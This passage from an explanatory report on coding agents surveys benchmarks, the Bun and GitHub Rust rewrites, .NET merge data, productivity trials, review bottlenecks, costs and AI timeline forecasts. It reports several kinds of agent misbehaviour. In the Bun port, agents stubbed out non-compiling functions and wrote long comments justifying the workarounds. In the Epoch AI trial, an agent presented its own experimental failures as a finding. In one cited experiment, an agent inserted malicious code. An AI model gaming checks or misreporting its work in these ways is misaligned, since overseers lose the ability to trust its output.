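The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, so the whole set took more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Grading combines unit tests, written criteria and other automatic checks. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro. This shows that automatic checks can capture more of what maintainers want, but this much preparation would make little sense for an ordinary two-hour change.

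Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The grading criteria also demand more on correctness and design. Scores fell for all six models in Cognition's comparison:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
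| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The new version requires larger changes and holds them to higher standards than the older one. The gap between the best and worst models was almost 22 points on the new version, compared with less than eight on the older one.

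Claude Fable 5.2 led Anthropic's November comparison with 49.1%. The score is the share of solutions that clear every blocker multiplied by those solutions' average mark, so it is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. If the solutions that cleared every blocker earned 80% of the available marks on average, they made up about 61% of all solutions. The share can't be below 49.1%, because the average mark can't exceed 100%. Fable 5.2 therefore cleared the maintainers' blockers on about half the tasks or more, while a predecessor would almost never have satisfied METR's reviewers in 2025.

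Models score lower on FrontierCode than on some benchmarks that use only tests, but code quality may not explain the whole difference. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), seven models scored between 82% and 93% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and between 42% and 53% on FrontierCode 1.1. The same models scored only 8% to 58% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4, so a benchmark can be very hard even if it doesn't grade whether a maintainer would accept the code. METR's study was much smaller and older, but it is better evidence that tests miss part of the job, because METR graded the same solutions both by tests and by whether a maintainer would accept them.

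### Code after hundreds of changes

FrontierCode and METR's study both grade one change at a time. A company keeps changing its software for years, and faults that one change introduces can make later changes harder. The number of breakages that tests miss is

missed breakages = m · q · (1 − c)

where m is the number of changes, q is the chance that a change breaks something, and c is the share of breakages that the tests catch. If 10% of changes break something, 1,000 changes leave 10 missed breakages when the tests catch 90%, and 50 when they catch half. An agent team can make 1,000 changes in a day, so a test suite that was good enough for a human team may not be good enough for agents. The formula also assumes that q stays constant. In Carlini's compiler, breakages became frequent near the end, when the program was large.

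Repeated code is part of the problem. Carlini found that agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to improve the overall design. Cursor's old harness also produced a much larger copy of SQLite than its new harness did with the same models. Anyone changing how the larger copy stores dates, for example, may have to find several versions of the same code.

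Greenblatt thought the code from his two large projects was low quality. He later developed methods that he thinks would have made most of it acceptable, though probably with some very bad parts left. His agents needed reminders to clean up the code even though this was in their instructions, so a harness may have to schedule cleanup as a separate task.

Agents might also be able to work with code that people find hard to maintain, because they read quickly and can rewrite a large component with little effort. METR thinks this could make standards for documentation and style matter less, but considers that somewhat unlikely because these standards help as projects get larger and more complex. Lattner's review of the compiler also suggests that such standards will still matter, since it found that agents do well in orderly code and add to the confusion in disorderly code.

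The two-person software factory is a more encouraging case, since urgent repairs stayed rare while the number of changes it made each month grew thirtyfold. But the team spent heavily on running tests, and urgent repairs are only the most visible sign of bad code. Counting them would not reveal a design that makes every new feature take twice as long.

### Epoch AI's trial of real work

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own office work, most of which has no automatic test. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

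*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Epoch AI would still have rejected every result or sent it back for changes. The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed broader judgement.

An agent can complete a task and still reach a false conclusion. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An ordinary software test would have passed because the program ran without crashing. To catch the error, a researcher would need to suspect a flaw in the experiment itself.

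In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newer ones in its title. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

The trial was stricter than an ordinary job in one respect, since a new employee can usually ask questions and revise a draft. The choice of tasks also put the models at a disadvantage. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate how much of the original job AI can do. Only some of the tasks involved programming, so the trial is better evidence about the work around software than about coding.

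### How much work has good tests

METR notes that much of the world's code has few explicit tests but gives no figure. We can make a rough estimate from Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions. When users understood the task reasonably well, up to a third of sessions ended with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. If a third of coding work has a usable test and developers spend 20% to 60% of their time coding, then agents could check their own results on work that takes up about 7% to 20% of developers' time.

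The lower figure for coding time covers adding new features and debugging in the Microsoft survey, while the higher one uses the broader definition that includes reorganising code. The one-third figure could be too low because some failed sessions also had good tests, or too high because an agent may pass weak tests that it wrote itself. If agents did all of this work instantly and nothing else changed, developers would finish their jobs about 1.07 to 1.25 times as fast.

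The share of tasks that are easy to verify differs greatly between kinds of work. Greenblatt went through AI research and found that relatively little of it was clearly easy to verify. Writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact description qualifies, because an agent can compare its results with those of a slow version known to work. Building well-specified internal tools often qualifies too. Making a full-scale training run more efficient does not, because each check would require an expensive experiment.

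Agents can also build tests, which increases the share of work that can be tested. StrongDM's agents, for example, built imitations of Slack and Okta to test against. Cursor's agents rebuilt SQLite without ready-made tests, so they had to base any checks on the manual or on what the models had already learned about the program. Their success is good evidence that a detailed specification can replace ready-made tests, though SQLite is so widely used that the models had probably learned a lot about it in training.

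A reference program or a detailed manual already contains the decisions needed to write tests. At the furniture shop, an agent could write two thorough sets of tests, one in which a return reduces the next instalment and one in which it cancels the last instalment, but it could not know which refund was right until the owner chose a rule.

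## What happened when companies tried it

Companies have had their most striking results with coding agents on projects where people had made the hard decisions years earlier. The clearest examples are rewrites, in which agents rebuild a working program in another programming language.

### Bun's port to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how instances of Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust in May 2026. Bun runs and packages code written in JavaScript and TypeScript. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Forgetting to release it, or releasing it twice, caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that contains such mistakes. Anthropic bought Bun in December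 2025, and Sumner had early access to Fable 5.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide for the other instances. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he ran the agents on the rest. At the peak, 64 instances worked in four copies of the code. For each piece of work, one instance wrote the code, two reviewed it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong.

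The first attempt lasted about two minutes before the agents began disrupting each other's uncommitted work with Git commands. Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced functions that didn't compile with empty ones and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and changing the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

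The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took two of the 11 days. None of the code worked at that point, so most of the remaining time went on getting it to work. Resolving circular dependencies exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, and when the agents first ran the full test suite on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, the number had fallen to 23.

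The verifier was Bun's existing test suite, which makes nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. The suite is in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version unchanged. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none skipped or deleted. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

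The port still introduced 19 known bugs, all of which the team had fixed by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one check that ran during development also added a file to a list. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but Rust leaves them out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added and live reloading failed in some projects. Another bug came from a placeholder value that an agent had left with a comment that a later phase would replace it. The placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

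However, the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. Building the same project 2,000 times in one process used to take 6.7 gigabytes of memory and now takes 0.6. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June and started about 10% faster on Linux. When Sumner published his account, Bun users could get the new version only as a preview, so more faults may have surfaced since.

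### GitHub's rebuild

GitHub took a slower route, spending about three and a half months moving the harness behind Copilot, its coding agent, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, according to *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). Toub is an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and both companies sell the tool he used. The migration took around $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

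Toub replaced one component at a time, whereas Sumner had replaced everything at once because he expected temporary code to get in the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that a software bridge let the old and new code run together, and that the team added the Rust code through 128 pull requests with automated tests and human review. The team shipped 135 releases during the migration. If a new component caused a problem, the fault was probably in the last few thousand lines added.

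Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes him as saying that the rest of the team kept adding features throughout. GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the code that lets other programs use the new runtime. Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

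In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when run as a separate process, and 6 to 21 times as fast when run inside another program. Users still had to switch on the second mode.

### Why rewriting suits agents

In a rewrite, agents can consult the old program and check their work against it, as they did in MirrorCode. The work also splits easily because each old file has a counterpart in the new program, and a planner doesn't have to invent a design. Engineer's Codex contrasts this with building a new product, where someone has to decide how a screen should feel or whether a feature should exist.

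Developers can sometimes check an agent's code against an exact standard. Willison (2026) quotes an account of porting part of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, an open-source browser, from C++ to Rust. The developer required byte-for-byte identical output from the old and new versions. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks instead of several months, with no known regressions. The developer chose what to port and in what order, and steered Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts rather than leaving a team of agents to work unattended.

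An old program is an incomplete guide when its behaviour depends on something nobody wrote down or tested. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss this hidden behaviour, and Bun's 19 regressions are consistent with that warning.

Two successes are also weak evidence of how often rewrites succeed, since companies have more reason to publicise rewrites that worked than ones they abandoned. In less dramatic recent examples, rewriting Shopify's Shop app took a core team of six engineers 12 weeks, and rewriting X's web app took just under six months. Rewrites are also a small part of most developers' work, because a company that has moved its program to Rust doesn't need to do so again the next year.

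### Ordinary changes

Most agents that companies were using by late 2025 worked on their own for much shorter stretches. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed people who build agent systems, and 86 of the systems were in use or in a pilot. In 68% of cases, the agent took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. An agent can fix a failing login test in ten steps, but it can't build a feature that takes several days.

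That survey covered all kinds of agents, not just coding agents, and recruited respondents through a conference, a meetup, an online course and social media. Tight limits on what agents could do unsupervised may also reflect what companies were willing to allow more than what the models could do. Respondents answered between July and October 2025, before the long unattended runs of 2026.

Microsoft has published an unusually detailed record of how coding agents performed on everyday work. Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers of .NET, its widely used programming platform, asked GitHub's cloud agent for 878 changes to the platform's 14 million lines of core code. They merged 535, rejected 253 and had not yet decided on the rest. Excluding undecided changes, the maintainers merged 67.9% of the agent's changes, compared with 87.1% of those from Microsoft staff and 79.7% of those from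 outside contributors.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Maintainers gave the agent smaller and clearer tasks, which should have raised its score, but they also closed some of its changes for reasons unrelated to quality. In one case, the agent correctly changed how .NET reads a certain text pattern, but it had to modify existing tests to do so, and the maintainer reviewing the change learned from those tests that the existing behaviour was deliberate. The maintainer dropped the idea and considered the result useful, though it counts as a failure.

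The maintainers later reversed only 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%), too few to show a real difference. These rates miss less visible defects, and human reviewers had already rejected the agent's worst work.

daily.dev, summarising the data, gives a success rate of 84.7% for cleaning up and removing code and 54.5% for making code faster. The agent could be very good at finding bugs. In one case it traced a fault in an unfamiliar part of the code to a single line, which might have taken the maintainer a day and took five minutes to review. It did badly when it had to choose a design. One change to a security function went through more than 20 revisions before the maintainer gave up on it.

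The success rate rose from 42% in the first month to 72% in December 2025, then stayed between 70% and 72% through March. The Microsoft team credits much of the rise to learning which tasks to assign and how to write instructions. Models kept improving during the plateau, so either the remaining failures had little to do with the model or the maintainers began assigning harder work. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

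The merged changes to .NET added about 95,000 lines in ten months. Two-thirds of those were tests, and roughly 28,000 were production code, compared with about a million lines in 11 days at Bun. Sumner had a much stronger model, but he could also delegate one large task in full, while .NET's maintainers had hundreds of small tasks that each needed someone's attention.

### Do developers finish sooner?

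Counting changes doesn't show how long they would have taken without AI. METR measured AI's effect on completion time in a randomised trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they meant to do anyway, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

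This result is out of date because it comes from early-2025 tools, which predate most of the agents in this section. It still shows that developers can be wrong about whether AI tools sped them up or slowed them down.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Period | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
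|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original group | from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later estimates point towards a speedup, but both intervals include zero effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the experiment, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

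An experiment that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI can miss most of AI's effect if developers withhold a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours either way, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the tenth task to avoid the risk of spending an extra 18 hours on it, the experiment will show no benefit.

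In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for larger gains within the data METR collected. The overall speedup was 6%, rising to 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially and 25% for the developer who gained most. So no participant worked several times as fast with AI, though developers who do may never have signed up.

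Time per task will also become a less reliable measure of productivity as people run more agents. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy and couldn't say how long each task had taken. Someone running four agents might also take longer on each task and still finish more tasks in a day.

### Review becomes the queue

When agents write changes faster than people can check them, unfinished reviews pile up. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for how long a change then waits. If changes arrive at random and the time each review takes varies widely, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

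W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes a reviewer can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive. A reviewer who can handle ten a day and receives eight finishes each one half a day after it arrives, on average. With nine a day, it takes a full day, and with nine and a half, two days. At ten or more, the queue grows without limit. A team can therefore get real benefit from its first few agents and then find that a slightly larger number brings everything to a crawl.

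The .NET maintainers found that agents can quickly fill the review queue. One maintainer assigned more than 20 issues to an agent from his phone in about an hour and had 22 pull requests to review by the evening. Reviewing one of the simpler ones took ten minutes, and at that rate all 22 would take nearly four hours. Rejected changes added to the work, because maintainers had to review about 147 of the agent's changes for every 100 they merged, compared with 115 of those written by Microsoft's staff. An AI reviewer comments on every change, but a person still decides whether to merge it. According to daily.dev, review had replaced writing code as the bottleneck.

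Supervising agents while they work takes attention too. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Most ran two to four, typically three. They missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and forgot which window belonged to which task. One said that with five or six sessions he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

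Long and colleagues then built a tool to make this easier. It helps the developer plan which tasks depend on each other, keeps a log of each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen participants each did one set of six short tickets with the tool and a matched set without it. With the tool, they completed 63% more tickets per minute, and 14 of them finished all six, compared with 8 without it. The most agents each participant ran at once averaged 3.3 with the tool and 2.3 without it.

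However, participants did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The tool showed which agent needed help but not whether its code was right. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. Even with this support, each person supervised about three agents, far fewer than the 2,000 in Cursor's browser project.

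Reading speed explains much of the gap. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. Three agents together would therefore write about 20 or more times as fast as one person can read. A careful reviewer gets through 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, so reading GitHub's 800,000 lines of Rust would take 330 to 670 hours. Toub spent three weeks, or about 120 working hours, on the whole project.

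Skimming an agent's code is risky. In another experiment that Long and colleagues describe, more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted malicious code, and 94% failed to notice it. Explicit warnings helped, but 56% of the developers who got them still accepted the code.

A company can shorten the review queue by reading less of the code, as GitHub and Bun did. They could do this because they had an old program to compare against and a large test suite, which covered part of the checking. A change that adds something new to .NET has no old version to match, and the agent that writes the code often writes its tests too. As merge-readiness scores improve, fewer changes should be rejected, but someone still has to read each acceptable change until the company trusts agents enough to merge some of them unread.

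### What companies pay

The two big rewrites both exceeded StrongDM's benchmark of $1,000 in tokens per engineer per day. GitHub's cost about $1,650 per working day, and Bun's cost $15,000 a day for 11 days. The cost per line was similar, at about 15 cents for GitHub and 16 cents for Bun, and close to the 20 cents per line for Carlini's C compiler at Anthropic.

By Sumner's count, Bun's agents wrote 690 million tokens, read 5.9 billion new ones and reread 72 billion from the cache. At $50, $10 and $1 per million respectively, twice the prices of Opus 4.8, the cost comes almost exactly to his total. At those prices, only about a fifth of the bill was for text the agents wrote, and the port would have cost roughly $810,000 without caching. If Bun's code averages 13 tokens per line, as Microsoft's does, the agents wrote about 50 tokens for every one that ended up in the million lines they added,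 and the rest went on reasoning, reviews and code they later replaced.

Companies can cut some of this cost without giving agents less work. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes four changes to Copilot's harness, such as shortening the results of some commands before the model reads them. GitHub tested each change by giving it to some users and not others, and each cut costs by 2.3% to 5.5%. If the savings combined fully, they would total about 13%, though GitHub cautions that they may overlap.

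Larger savings come from stopping unneeded work, as Pike's startup did when it cut its $10,000 weekly bill. Bun spent far more per day but finished its port, probably because the port had a clear end and a test suite for separating useful work from waste.

None of these companies compared similar engineers with different token budgets, so their results don't show whether the heaviest spenders ship more because they spend more. An engineer with a well-tested migration to do will use a lot of tokens and merge a lot of code. Giving the same budget to a colleague who is waiting for a decision about refunds would mostly increase the bill. Microsoft's record of .NET changes can't answer the question either, because it omits the cost of the agents and their test runs.

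A company could test this by assigning token budgets at random for a few months, then counting finished features and later defects. Lines of code and pull requests would be poor measures because agents can easily produce more of both without giving customers anything new.

### Jobs for software developers

The two rewrites took no work from anyone, because neither company would otherwise have done them. This is so even though companies might be expected to hire fewer engineers if one engineer with agents can do what three would have done in a year. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time, and Toub writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. The .NET agent also worked largely on tasks that people hadn't got round to. One in five of the issues linked to its changes had been open for more than two years.

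For a while, agents can do work that was never worth paying a person to do, without replacing anyone. But they could still replace developers who mostly do small, well-specified tasks, because agents do those best. These developers are often beginners.

Employment of young developers was already falling before agents became capable. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records and found that by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had kept growing. One would expect this pattern if AI took over beginners' tasks and left experienced people to direct it.

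The timing fits agents badly, however. Even McCarthy, who is enthusiastic about them, dates their usefulness on long jobs to late 2024, about two years after the fall began. Chatbots and tools that complete lines of code were available earlier and may have contributed. But American interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A hiring freeze mostly shuts out people who don't yet have a job, so it would hurt the youngest developers most even if AI had no effect.

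Agents therefore can't have started the decline, and the payroll records end too early to show whether agents have since made it worse. To separate the causes, economists would need to compare junior hiring since 2025 at companies that adopted agents early with hiring at similar companies that did not.

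## Forecasts and what they rest on

Most forecasts that give a date for automated programming are about the leading AI companies. These companies use agents heavily, and if agents took over AI research, progress in everything else might speed up too. The dates range from 2027 to mid-century, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones.

### What the forecasters are dating

The forecasting group AI Futures Project predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Greenblatt applies a similar test to all AI research and development. He says AI reaches "parity" when the leading company would lose less by firing everyone there who programs or does machine-learning research than by going back to the AI of 2020. He defines full automation as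 the point when firing those people would slow progress by only about 5%.

A company can pass the first two tests while people still do important work. In an invented example, a company's engineers alone would finish 100 features a year, its agents alone 150, and both together 400. The company would rather lose the engineers than the agents, so it has an automated coder, but without the engineers it would finish 250 fewer features a year.

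### Greenblatt's forecast for 2026

In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity in AI research and development by the end of 2028 and a chance of about 26% for full automation, up from about 15% previously. His median date for parity is early 2031, and he cites early 2030 as the median of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. For parity that also extends to the physical industries AI depends on, such as mining and manufacturing, his median is late 2034 and Cotra's is mid-2032, though his definition also includes fighting wars.

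Greenblatt moved his forecast dates earlier largely because agents had done so well on large tasks that are easy to verify. He doesn't think doing well on such tasks is enough to automate AI research, which also needs judgement. He thinks judgement improves more slowly, perhaps because it comes mostly from pretraining, the early stage of training on large amounts of text. He guesses that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall, but he expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026.

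His boldest short-term forecast was that by the end of 2026, agents would have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% success on easy-to-verify software tasks that need few new ideas. He expected the horizon at 90% success to be only hours or days.

The main benchmarks can't confirm Greenblatt's claim, because their longest tasks would take a person months, not years. Their results are mixed. Opus 4.7 nearly rebuilt a program that would take a person weeks, but no agent passed more than 30% of the time on SWE-Marathon, which had tight time limits. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Some of those tasks are open-ended, so the update doesn't test the claim directly.

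Bun's port is the best evidence for his view, since Sumner thought it would have taken three engineers a year. But Sumner spent most of the 11 days steering the agents. A 50% horizon also means succeeding on half of a fair sample of such jobs, and publicised rewrites aren't a fair sample because companies choose which ones to publicise. A horizon of a few years now looks plausible for rewrites, but a horizon of decades would need much stronger evidence than anyone has published.

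### Do long projects get easier to divide?

In January 2026, Cotra expected METR's 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 then succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take a person more than eight hours. Within a few weeks of her first forecast, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her guess to over 100 hours and predicted that METR would struggle to make tasks hard enough to check it.

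She was right about the measurement problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

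Cotra also argues that longer software tasks are easier to divide. Several people can hardly share the job of debugging one failing test. They could split a day's work on a browser game, but the pieces would keep affecting each other. A month's work on an online shop divides fairly well, with one person on the checkout and another on the stock system. If this pattern continues, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving, with some agents managing the others.

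She doubts that this would fully work. She suggests that dividing a six-month project into pieces that can each be done without understanding the whole might take two months. That is over 300 working hours, so agents with an 80-hour horizon could do each piece but not the planning.

### Turning a speedup into a date

The AI Futures Project used to base its date for an automated coder on METR's time horizons. Nobody could say what horizon an automated coder would need, so in August 2026 the group gave most weight to a different measure, the speedup that AI gives programmers at AI companies. Its simple version assumes that the speedup minus one doubles at regular intervals. The wait is then

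months = d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's speedup, U is the speedup that an automated coder would give, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, chose 2, 20 and 5 as his medians. These give 21 months, or May 2028. That is close to the mid-2028 median he had in the spring, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved forward from late 2029.

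Changing one input at a time shows how firm the date is:

| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | early 2030 |
| Today's speedup is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Speedup needed is 32 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters a great deal and is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another that the company began using internally months later. But the earlier figure is a median among people picked for heavy use of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean from another survey. People also misjudge their own speedup, as METR's 2025 trial showed. A constant bias would distort the trend less than the size of the speedup, but staff may have become more enthusiastic over time. After a correction for one unusually strong model, the surveys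 suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because his colleague Eli Lifland and Greenblatt both thought the doubling time was longer.

This calculation has no input for the number of agents running in parallel or for how much each additional agent contributes. The group's full model combines the work of people and agents into one quantity of coding labour and fits it to the observed speedup. That speedup already includes any benefit from larger teams of agents, so extending the trend assumes that the benefit keeps growing. If part of the recent rise came from engineers going from one agent to five, going from five to 25 might add less. A limit like Trammell's would then make the date later than the formula predicts.

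The group also extrapolated time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same forecasters chose the inputs each time and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another member, thought the full model was too confident and put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%.

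### Why the dates moved in November

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

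Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system that would lead a company to prefer relying on AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A superhuman researcher would presumably have to program, so the forecast implies an automated coder by some point in 2027, months earlier than the date based on Kokotajlo's August inputs.

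Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The February date comes from running the group's model many times and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. Before November, even the most aggressive version of the model gave an acceleration this large less than a 4% chance. That is a good reason to revise the model, but also a reason to doubt METR's estimate, whose range includes almost no acceleration.

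Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would require individual researchers to work about ten times as fast, with much uncertainty. Computing power accounts for part of AI progress, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Her estimate is higher because new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

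The answer depends heavily on METR's starting figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, similar assumptions give a labour speedup of only about threefold before the adjustment for harder ideas.

Cotra stresses that a tenfold speedup is worth much more than nine extra colleagues, because ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour. It is as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this speedup by hiring any number of people. If she is right, agents already avoid some of the limits on large human teams, although her calculation doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of more instances.

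Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating it as the expected outcome. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down.

### Why a panel of experts says 2050

Much later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May, well before METR's investigation. The milestone was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

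- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening this century. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance by roughly 2057.

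The same experts expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the superforecasters said 2028. So the late date for general intelligence isn't simply due to asking a more sceptical group. Doing eight-hour tasks is much easier than automating programming, but the date for general intelligence also depends on the slowest occupation to automate. Suppose 50 kinds of non-physical work each had a 95% chance of meeting the standard by some date. If those chances were independent, there would be only an 8% chance that all 50 met it. In reality one breakthrough could help many occupations at once, so the chance would be higher than that.

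Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to work that a program can't score, as Newsroom America notes. Forecasters who expect all other work to be automated within a few years of programming think that automated researchers would soon solve this problem. Those who expect a gap of decades must think that the solution will take longer, or that AI research will speed up less.

### A browser three years early

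In early January 2026, Willison predicted that by 2029 somebody would have built a full web browser mostly with AI assistance, and that this would not be surprising. He thought the existing tests for browsers would make the job much easier. Within weeks, Lin announced Cursor's browser, and Willison wrote that he might have been off by three years.

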